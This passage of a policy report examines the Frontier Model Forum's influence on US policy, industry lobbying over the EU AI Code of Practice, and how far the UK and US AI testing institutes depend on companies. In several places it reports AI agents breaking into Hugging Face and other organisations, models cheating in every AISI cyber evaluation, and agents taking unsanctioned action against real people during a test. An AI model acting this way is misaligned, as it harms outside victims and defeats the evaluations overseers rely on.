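The clearest case of policy influence without lobbying is the Frontier Model Forum's comment on a proposed NIST standard for testing AI. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. It recommended that the appendix draw on emerging practices, and pointed NIST to four technical reports documenting those practices, all of which the Forum had written using its members' expertise. It also recommended sending the draft to the international committee that sets AI standards.

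If NIST agreed to every request, the members' current practice would be written into a Forum report, then into a US standard and perhaps an international one. Legislators who need a definition of adequate testing often refer to such standards, so the practice could end up in law.

Meserole told Congress that the Forum contributes to standards efforts, citing a project at INCITS, an American standards organisation, to write a standard for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. He did not say how much of the work the Forum had done. Standards committees include other participants who can object, so they are harder to steer than a private meeting with an official.

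The four reports could raise minimum safety standards in the same way. Five of the twelve published safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 did not commit to bringing out a model's full abilities in testing. A NIST appendix based on the Forum's report on capability assessments would give the companies behind those five something to copy. Whether that would improve safety depends on what the appendix leaves out, which is hard to judge from a comment on an outline.

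### What the Forum told officials about agents

In March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Frontier Model Forum advised CAISI on the security of AI agents. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) lists four main concerns: agents taking harmful actions, leaks of sensitive data, tampering during training, and unsafe configuration. It describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, as a "currently unsolved weakness". The Forum's members sell agents, so this admission went against their commercial interest.

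The Forum's advice partly anticipated what happened. It recommended guidance on how several agents should work together, and in July about 700 agents joined the attack. It also warned that a badly configured agent could turn a small problem into a serious breach. Anthropic's models got into three organisations because the test machines had unintended internet access.

The Forum called prompt injection a core driver of harmful actions by agents, which suggests that the main danger comes from outside attackers. In the July attack, the agents took harmful actions on their own. None of the Forum's five recommendations covered monitoring agents inside the companies during training or telling victims after an attack. The omission may only reflect the questions CAISI asked, and the Forum did publish a brief on incident reporting two months later. But companies advising a government on agent security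 had more reason to discuss their customers' mistakes than their own.

### Where members speak for themselves

Members also file their own comments. Anthropic (2026) answered CAISI's request on the same day as the Forum. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) compares the responses and finds broad agreement that NIST should add to its existing guidance instead of creating a parallel framework. Amazon, a Forum member, said security limits would help companies use agents. The Forum, Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued that protections inside the model were not enough.

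Three of those four are not Forum members, so the Forum was not pushing a view held only by the companies that fund it. That is reassuring about its honesty, but it also makes the Forum less important as a source of information, since CAISI would have heard the same advice without it.

The AI Action Plan is a better test because the White House invited ideas on any subject. According to Just Security, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sent its own response. OpenAI and Google asked for federal preemption of state AI laws and for legal protection for training models on copyrighted material. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, while Google complained that existing export rules overburdened American companies. The Forum's response contains nothing on preemption, copyright or export controls.

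The Forum's requests on government testing and research overlap with its members' own, but it is silent on the subjects worth the most money to them. This is evidence against its being a front, which would be expected to help with those subjects. But the members disagreed about export controls, and each of them appoints a director, so the Forum would probably have stayed silent whether or not it had a policy against lobbying.

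General trade associations also take part. The Computer & Communications Industry Association sent a response to CAISI (CCIA, 2026). TechNet (2025), which says its members include many of the country's leading AI developers, and the US Chamber of Commerce both commented on the NIST testing standard on the same day as the Forum. The Chamber's comment, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), praised NIST's process as a way to get voluntary standards based on industry expertise. The Forum was therefore one of several industry groups supporting voluntary standards, and the others do not promise to avoid lobbying.

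### State bills and federal preemption

The Forum's list contains no comment on any state bill, including California's SB 1047, SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is not in the Forum, supported the bill. The Forum sent its comment on misuse to NIST on 9 September, while the bill was waiting for Newsom's decision. He vetoed it on 29 September.

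The next attempt, SB 53, became law in California in 2025 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. That August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September.

In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which places similar duties on large developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version and called for a federal law. The members' positions moved closer together as the bills became less demanding. This could be because the companies will accept a law that mostly requires what they already do, or because the early bills were badly drafted.

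The Forum's silence is most surprising on the other two Californian bills, since both concern third-party assessment, one of its main subjects. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. The Forum published a technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025. A body that only wanted to inform legislators could have sent them that report without taking a position on either bill.

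In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned enforcement of many state AI laws for ten years. OpenAI and Google had asked two months earlier for federal law to override state AI laws, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

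Preemption matters here because it would give the Forum's technical work more influence. Congress could replace state laws with a federal requirement to follow a NIST standard based on the Forum's reports. Some members would then have got the override they lobbied for, and the Forum would have supplied the content of the standard while keeping its promise not to lobby. There is no evidence that anyone planned this, and Anthropic's opposition to the 2025 ban makes a joint plan unlikely, but the result would be the same without one.

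### The money

The Forum's budget is too small for a serious lobbying operation. Siviq's copy of its first tax return shows just over $1 million in expenses for the year to June 2024. The largest expenses after pay were legal fees of about $202,000 and advertising of about $165,000. The return reports no political campaign activity. The Forum's revenue in fiscal 2025 was $3 million, or $500,000 per member if the six members paid equally.

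The "subject to proxy tax" mark in the raw data from the Forum's return is not suspicious, because that field corresponds to a question about whether the organisation collects dues. Proxy tax applies to business leagues that spend dues on lobbying without telling their members. The accounting firm James Moore's *Form 990 Article Series 03* explains that any business league receiving dues must fill in the lobbying section, however little it lobbies. In that section, the Forum reported in-house lobbying of $2,000 or less.

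That figure depends on the definition of lobbying. The IRS, the US tax agency, counts direct communication with certain senior executive officials as lobbying when it is meant to influence their official actions. Communication with Congress counts under the tax regulations if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Meserole named no bill, so his testimony would not count under the tax rules either.

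Tax is unlikely to be the reason for the no-lobbying policy, though. If the Forum had spent a tenth of its $3 million on lobbying, its members could not have deducted $300,000 from their taxable profits, which would have cost them a total of $63,000 at the 21% corporate tax rate. Meserole's own explanation is more convincing. He says the Forum needs officials to trust what it tells them about AI, and that they would trust a lobbyist less.

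The members spend much more on their own lobbying. The table gives approximate figures for 2025, the latest full year. The federal disclosures cover lobbying on every subject, so Meta's figure includes privacy and child safety as well as AI.

| Organisation | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | $3 million | All revenue, fiscal 2025 |
| Meta | $26 million | Federal lobbying |
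| OpenAI | $3 million | Federal lobbying |
| Anthropic | $3 million | Federal lobbying |
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Money raised for election campaigns |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each spend several times as much on federal lobbying as OpenAI or Anthropic. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, spent more than $70 million in 2024. Meta declares about €10 million a year in lobbying spending in the EU Transparency Register, more than three times the Forum's worldwide revenue.

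Leading the Future is a political committee that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. It has campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. That gift was more than six times the Forum's annual revenue.

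A $500,000 fee would be about 2% of Meta's federal lobbying spending, but about 70% of the $720,000 Anthropic reported for 2024. The smaller members could therefore have had a stronger reason to value any influence that came with membership. That reason has weakened, since Anthropic was spending about four times as much by 2025.

### Whether a front would add anything

Most of the 49 requests concern how to test models, and none mentions a bill, so they give little support to the critics who called the Forum a lobby from its first day. Confino's report on the launch, whose headline suggested the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby", described it as a trade organisation formed to craft new regulations.

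The defence is that companies with such large lobbying budgets do not need a front. At the June 2026 hearing, for example, Google did not need Meserole to get its views before the subcommittee. It sent its own witness, the vice president who runs its threat intelligence group, and her statement, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (Joyce, 2026), described how her team protects Google and its customers.

But the defence is based on the Forum's budget, and the Forum's value to its members would come from its credibility, which money can't easily buy. The witness list in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) includes both Joyce and Meserole, so Google had an employee at the hearing as well as the head of a body it helps to fund and direct. Legislators know that Joyce works for Google. Meserole can speak as the head of a non-profit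 concerned with safety, and he told them about its six members and its policy against lobbying, which makes him more persuasive than another corporate witness would be.

The no-lobbying policy therefore protects the public from lobbying by the Forum but makes the Forum's reports more influential. Officials should question those reports as they would a company's, especially about what was left out. The policy is still worth having, because without it the Forum could campaign for preemption with the authority of a safety body, which would be much worse.

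In September 2024 the Forum asked NIST to treat marginal risk more explicitly in its guidance on misuse, and the revised draft that NIST published in January 2025 gave the idea more prominence. But other commenters, including supporters of openly released models, wanted the same change and may have been the ones who persuaded NIST. To tell whether the Forum's advice mattered, researchers would need to find a change that only the Forum had requested.

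## Industry influence on the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, puts legal duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", have the heaviest duties. They must test these models, reduce the dangers, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The EU Code of Practice fills in such details, and a company that signs and follows it can use it to show compliance with the Act.

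According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU put the details in a voluntary code because legislators had added general-purpose AI to the AI Act late and left the provisions on it vague, and the usual standards process was too slow to fill the gap. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes the Code as what remained after tech companies had weakened the binding duties in the Act. Both accounts can be true, since vague provisions suit companies that expect to help interpret them.

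### Who wrote it and who had access

In September 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed thirteen outside experts to write the Code, chosen partly for their independence, including the absence of financial interests. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical safeguards. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

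About 1,000 participants could comment. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first and 336 on the second.

Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission invited fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, including all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions through an online platform, where participants voted for the ones they wanted answered. In meetings they could not unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis. Campaigners had long asked for their own workshop. They got one after the third draft, when, according to one campaigner, the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

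Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. Other participants did far outnumber the developers, but a company with a private meeting can raise its questions there without winning a vote on which ones get answered.

The Commission rejected the campaigners' charge. Its spokesperson said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim about channels is wrong, because the European Commission (2025) had announced in March that it would offer dedicated workshops to model providers and representatives of member states, and that the experts planned to invite campaigners and other industries to additional ones. A better defence would have been that only the developers know whether some tests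 are feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include campaigners.

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published in June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the more serious allegation that a few leading American companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. The article is an opinion piece, but Nemitz had retired that year from a senior post at the Commission.

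The Commission also hired three consultancies and research organisations to help run the process. One, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant. Another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments could easily influence which ones the experts notice, but nobody has shown that this happened.

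### Four safety rules from draft to draft

The table follows four provisions from the first draft to the final text.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Sufficient testing of models with systemic risk | Only if the model might add risk to what was already on the market, or the company lacked expertise | Unless the model is as safe as one already shown to be safe, or the company can't find a qualified tester |
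| Risks every company must assess | Six | Five | Four, plus any others the company identifies |
| Reports to the regulator | Serious incidents and near misses | Serious incidents, with near misses optional | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days |
| Publication | Safety framework and reports on each model | The same, or similar documents | Summaries, where these help to deal with the risks |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is the most useful of these documents for studying influence, because the experts added notes in which they explain many changes and often mention who wanted them.

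According to the notes, model providers objected to the independent testing requirement, arguing that there were too few qualified testers, that the work could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might become a "de facto pre-approval regime". Some providers wanted testing to be entirely voluntary, while other participants wanted a stricter rule than the one in the first draft. The experts kept the requirement but narrowed it, and made clear that a company could disagree with its testers' recommendations.

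The narrower version relied on marginal risk, an idea the Forum was urging on American officials in the same months. A company could skip outside testing of a risk if it had the expertise to assess that risk and could show that its model added no danger beyond that of advanced models already on the EU market. Those models did not need to have been shown to be safe. The final text closes most of that gap by requiring comparison with a model already shown to be safe. There is no sign that the idea came from the Forum. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already called for less testing of models that resembled ones in safe use.

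The testing rule had begun to tighten by March. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the safeguards in the third draft were "considerably diluted" from the first, but that it had become harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Industry bodies still called the assessments burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

The Code's list of risks got shorter as it was redrafted. The first draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second merged automated research into loss of control. The third required companies to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced abilities. The campaigners' best evidence of industry influence is that Google and Microsoft had used identical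 wording to ask for discrimination to be optional, in confidential papers they sent to EU governments. They may have coordinated directly, or both may have copied a trade association's text.

The experts justified the change by arguing that a model's developer cannot foresee everything other companies will build with it, so those companies should be responsible for protecting people's rights. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the final version also requires developers to draw up their own list of systemic risks by considering a set of factors. A company that does not want to test for discrimination can probably find a reason to leave it off the list.

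Corporate Europe Observatory also blames the second draft for creating a lower tier of optional risks, such as those to privacy and democracy. But the first draft already had such a tier, and the second was stricter because it required companies to consider these risks rather than just allowing them to.

The experts did not attribute the change on near misses to anyone. They wrote that two passages of the first draft were inconsistent, since only one mentioned near misses, and that respondents generally liked the reporting rule. A duty to report near misses might have covered OpenAI's outage on 4 July 2026, three days before its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The deadlines in the final text clearly tighten the reporting rule, although they start only once a company learns of an incident.

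Model providers openly asked for the change to the publication rule, saying that publishing a report on every model was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The experts replied that they had eased the rule by letting companies remove commercially sensitive information, but the first draft already allowed that. The real concession was letting companies publish the shorter document that usually accompanies a new model. The final text eased the rule further.

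Providers won a similar change to when they send private reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Under the first draft, companies would send the report before releasing the model. Under the second, it was due on the day of release, because providers feared that an earlier date would suggest they needed permission. The experts only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier.

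The second draft also had measurable targets, such as giving outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a request. In the third draft, the experts dropped every target and told participants not to expect any in the final version. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

### What the companies did not get

Some providers wanted independent testing to be voluntary, but they did not get this change. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, businesses also pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, but it refused. In April 2025, the US government's mission to the EU sent a letter that criticised the Code and pushed for a pause in implementing the Act, but it did not get the pause. Meta complained of "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper and demanded significant changes, but too few were made for Meta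 to sign the Code.

Companies seem to have fought hardest over copyright, and they also did best there. A representative of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to the safety rules was nothing compared with resistance to the copyright rules. The second draft would have required companies to check that data they obtained from others respected copyright. The third required them only to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information about that data.

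The Forum's list of publications contains no submission on the Code, so its members represented themselves. The older Partnership on AI did take part, according to its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. But the Forum had little need to ask for a role, because from the first draft the experts encouraged companies to share tests and good practice, "potentially facilitated by industry organisations", and the Forum is the obvious organisation to facilitate this.

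### Existing practice as a rule for everyone

The experts started from what the leading companies already did. Their listed sources for the first draft included existing best practices and the Seoul commitments, and the central duty in the safety chapter is to adopt a safety framework. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticized the third draft for drawing largely on companies' existing practices and voluntary pledges.

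The second draft includes all nine common elements that METR found in the first three frameworks, such as full testing of a model's abilities and conditions for halting development. By December 2025 the frameworks of the Forum's members had nearly all of these elements, so this part of the Code meant very few new written commitments for them. It meant many more for Cohere, which had fewer than half of the elements, and for Mistral, which had no framework. This part of the Code would raise the minimum safety standard if firms outside the leading group followed it.

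Leading firms can easily make written commitments. Anthropic can rewrite its voluntary policy whenever it likes, and did so in February 2026. But it now relies on its commitments under the Code to comply with the law, so it would have to justify to a regulator any decision to abandon them.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the Code has raised minimum safety standards. Mistral signed it in 2025 and by July 2026 still had not published a safety framework. Mistral may still be complying, because the Code requires companies to show their frameworks to the AI Office but to publish only a summary, and only in some cases. The requirement also applies only to models advanced enough to carry systemic risk. Providers asked for the change to the publication rules, which has made it harder to check the strongest argument for the Code, that it raises minimum standards.

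### Who signed

The signatures are on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, which lists 21 companies that accepted the whole Code.

| | Forum members | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Signed everything | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Mistral, Cohere, IBM, Aleph Alpha and 12 others |
| Signed the safety chapter only | None | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others |

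The two American exceptions don't show that Forum members are careful and outsiders careless. Meta passed the Forum's admission test and then refused to sign a code built largely on practices it already claimed to follow. It had announced its refusal in February 2025, five months before the final text, so the decision may have had more to do with bargaining or American politics than with any particular rule. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration later accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

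xAI accepted only the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) reported on 31 July. Critics of safety rules often suspect that laggards will avoid them, but this one took the safety rules and left the rest. Its behaviour was less encouraging. In August 2025 xAI published a final safety framework without the specific thresholds in its draft, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave it an F. A signature with no enforcement behind it seems to have had little effect on the firm that most needed to improve.

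Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek, must still show by other means that they comply with the AI Act if they offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. They will probably face closer scrutiny and larger fines than signatories.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties on new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, require access to a model and order a company to withdraw one, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, far more than a voluntary body could impose.

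A month after those powers began, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for industry-led safety standards, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). They said that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cybersecurity risks and avoid a "race to the bottom". The timing is equally consistent with an attempt to soften enforcement and a response to the summer's hacking incidents, which had led governments to ask what the companies were doing.

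The argument matters because the Code is temporary. The experts wrote that it may serve as a bridge until formal European standards replace it, and the AI Office can encourage updates in the meantime. Companies that lead the standards work could therefore win back in committee some of what they lost in 2025, or could add precautions that nobody had thought of then. In a peer-reviewed study published in August 2026, Oleart and Flores Moleón warned that the EU's system was giving technology companies a growing role in carrying out the rules meant to govern them. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* summarises their concerns, which include regulatory capture.

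### What the drafts can prove

The first draft alone drew 354 submissions, so almost any change would match someone's request. A change that Google wanted is therefore weak evidence of industry influence by itself. Carpenter and Moss's conditions for showing capture, discussed earlier, would also require evidence that the request plausibly caused the change and that the change left the public worse off.

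The change in the timing of reports passes the first of those tests more clearly than anything else in the record, because the experts wrote that they changed the rule in response to providers' objections. It is harder to show that the change hurt the public. Legislators had not given the Commission the power to approve models before release, and a code that created this power in practice would have gone beyond the Act. Still, the AI Office could have learned something useful from having a report for two weeks, even without the power to block a release.

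The evidence that industry influenced the change on discrimination is weaker, because the companies sent their papers to governments rather than to the experts, who had their own reason for the change. The evidence of harm is stronger, because people who suffer discrimination from an AI system now have less protection from the model's developer than the first draft would have given them. On independent testing, providers won a concession in December 2024 but had lost much of it by July 2025.

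The drafts show that companies influenced the Code, mostly on disclosure, copyright and harms to people's rights, and much less on the catastrophic risks that the Forum was set up to address. Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction stayed on the compulsory list throughout. This could be because the companies sincerely cared about those dangers, or because the rules on them required little change from companies whose existing frameworks already covered them.

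The public record is thinnest for the last four months, between the third draft and the final text. The experts worked behind closed doors during that time and, if Nemitz and Oueslati are right, a few companies could read material that was closed to everyone else. They also say that some people in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by whether big companies signed it, which meant those companies could threaten not to sign. Minutes of the provider workshops would help to settle whether any did, but participants say that the organisers promised to circulate them and never did.

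## How far government AI institutes depend on the companies

The European Commission can now fine a developer that refuses to let it examine a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test advanced models, have no such power. They get models before release only because the companies agree to provide them. Critics conclude that governments learn about AI from the industry they are supposed to watch. Defenders reply that the institutes let governments check the companies' claims themselves.

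An AI institute could lack information that only companies have, need their consent to run a test, or adopt their view of which risks matter. Both sides tend to treat these as a single kind of dependence, but they can occur separately. A tax inspector relies on a company's books for information but does not need its permission to read them or have to accept its idea of what counts as income. A law that compelled access would remove an AI institute's need for consent, but it would not help if the institute had stopped looking for dangers the industry ignores.

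### Money and staff

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | About £66 million ($88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | About 100 | About 30 or fewer |
| Head | Henry de Zoete | An acting director since July 2026 |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |
| Public reports on models | Continuing | Halted by the White House in June 2026 |

The British budget comes from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, and the figure of 100 staff comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the American budget has stayed at $10 million for three years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press'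 *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the funding ratio at about eight. Both ratios are roughly right. Transformer's is lower because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund as CAISI funding.

A testing institute with a small budget may underestimate what a model can do. In work with the testing company Irregular, AISI found that evaluators need to let recent models process very large amounts of text to measure how well they can carry out cyberattacks. A tester who cannot afford that could truthfully report that a model failed at an attack it would have completed with more computing power. The developer can afford these tests, so a poorly funded institute has to rely more on the developer's own results.

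Both governments also struggle to hire. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. In Britain, slow security clearance can stop experts who have not lived there long from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

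In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, nearly twice its current annual budget, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment that would have provided it.

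OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests it does not want the government to be ignorant about AI. But it may have preferred CAISI's scientists to the security officials competing with them for control of testing, who seemed more likely to delay a release.

### Permission to test

Under AISI's voluntary agreements, a developer provides a model before release, AISI tries to make it give dangerous help, and the developer can then fix the weaknesses AISI finds. Xander Davies, who leads one of AISI's testing teams, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. His team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

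Ministers have not made this access a legal right. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Six months later, another MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their latest models before release. The government replied that it does not give a running commentary on testing, so Parliament might not have found out if a company had refused (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

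Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model available only to approved partners, without first giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. In September 2026, De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

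Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an American official described it as the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. So it is unclear whether Anthropic or Washington kept Mythos 5.1 from the British.

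On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. British officials had spent weeks negotiating with the US government and the companies to keep AISI's access, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan as saying that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

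In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a regulator with the power to compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such a law would work against a company that was merely reluctant, but less well against one that Washington had told to refuse, because the company would have to disobey one government or the other. MLex also reported that a Commons committee concluded in July that American restrictions showed Britain could lose critical technology even because of a decision by an ally.

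American companies have worked with CAISI under voluntary agreements since the Biden administration. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the White House then told it to take the announcement down while officials finished an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

President Trump signed the order at the start of June, setting up a voluntary scheme in which the government tests frontier models and gets early access to those with advanced cyber abilities, with a 30-day review period. OpenAI said it would comply. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Dave Kasten called the review period a reasonable compromise, while Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the order a mistake that prepared the way for licensing. Ball also objected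 that the administration was classifying how the scheme would work. That secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much choice the companies have.

AI companies may have less freedom to refuse testing than the word "voluntary" suggests. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These actions give companies a good reason to volunteer their next models for testing. CAISI, the US testing institute, played only a small part in those decisions, according to Transformer, so the US government depends much less on the companies' consent than CAISI does. Britain's AISI has no comparable power behind it. As of September 2026, the evidence supports critics who say AISI needs permission to do its job, although some of that permission must come from Washington.

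### Who can stop a report

An institute that needs companies' goodwill might let them decide what it publishes, but the clearest known case of an institute being told to stop publishing involved the White House. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they carried out the new order. OpenAI was among the companies that told the administration CAISI's power was worth preserving.

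One assessment bearing CAISI's name appeared on AISI's website in July. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at cyberattacks. As of November, CAISI was still not publishing its own research.

CAISI's leadership has been just as exposed to politics. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (cited in Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked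 to report there informally.

Some critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. That could happen, particularly if officials who want light rules gain control. But the official who stopped the reports in June wanted testing to give more weight to security, and the companies disagreed.

AISI has kept publishing results, including some unfavourable to developers. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. A separate incident report described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's own tests, and in October AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way. The incident embarrassed AISI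 as well as Anthropic, because AISI was running the test. AISI has tightened its security and says that work remains. The lapse also gives developers a defensible reason to withhold a dangerous model from AISI in future.

These reports show that companies do not have a general veto over negative findings, but not whether AISI has softened or dropped other findings to protect its access. The institute has become more open over time. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted detailed evaluations of only two named models, compared with 22 models that AISI had tested but not named. In 2026 AISI named GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra in the titles of its reports.

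Parliament has had more trouble getting AISI's attention than the companies have. De Zoete wrote in September that AISI was in "daily conversation" with industry partners. That month Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter that the committee had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested (Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Daily contact with developers is part of a tester's work, but the people meant to hold AISI to account should not have to wait that long.

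### Where the expertise comes from

The people interviewed in 2024 about industry influence thought companies had the most influence when they supplied the government's standards and measurements. If the institutes depend on companies in this way, we should find company people in their senior posts, tests that use company methods and guidance based on company papers.

The institutes have hired people from AI companies. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute says it hired experts from top industry and academic labs. AISI's directors have had stronger links to government. An interim director appointed in 2025 came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

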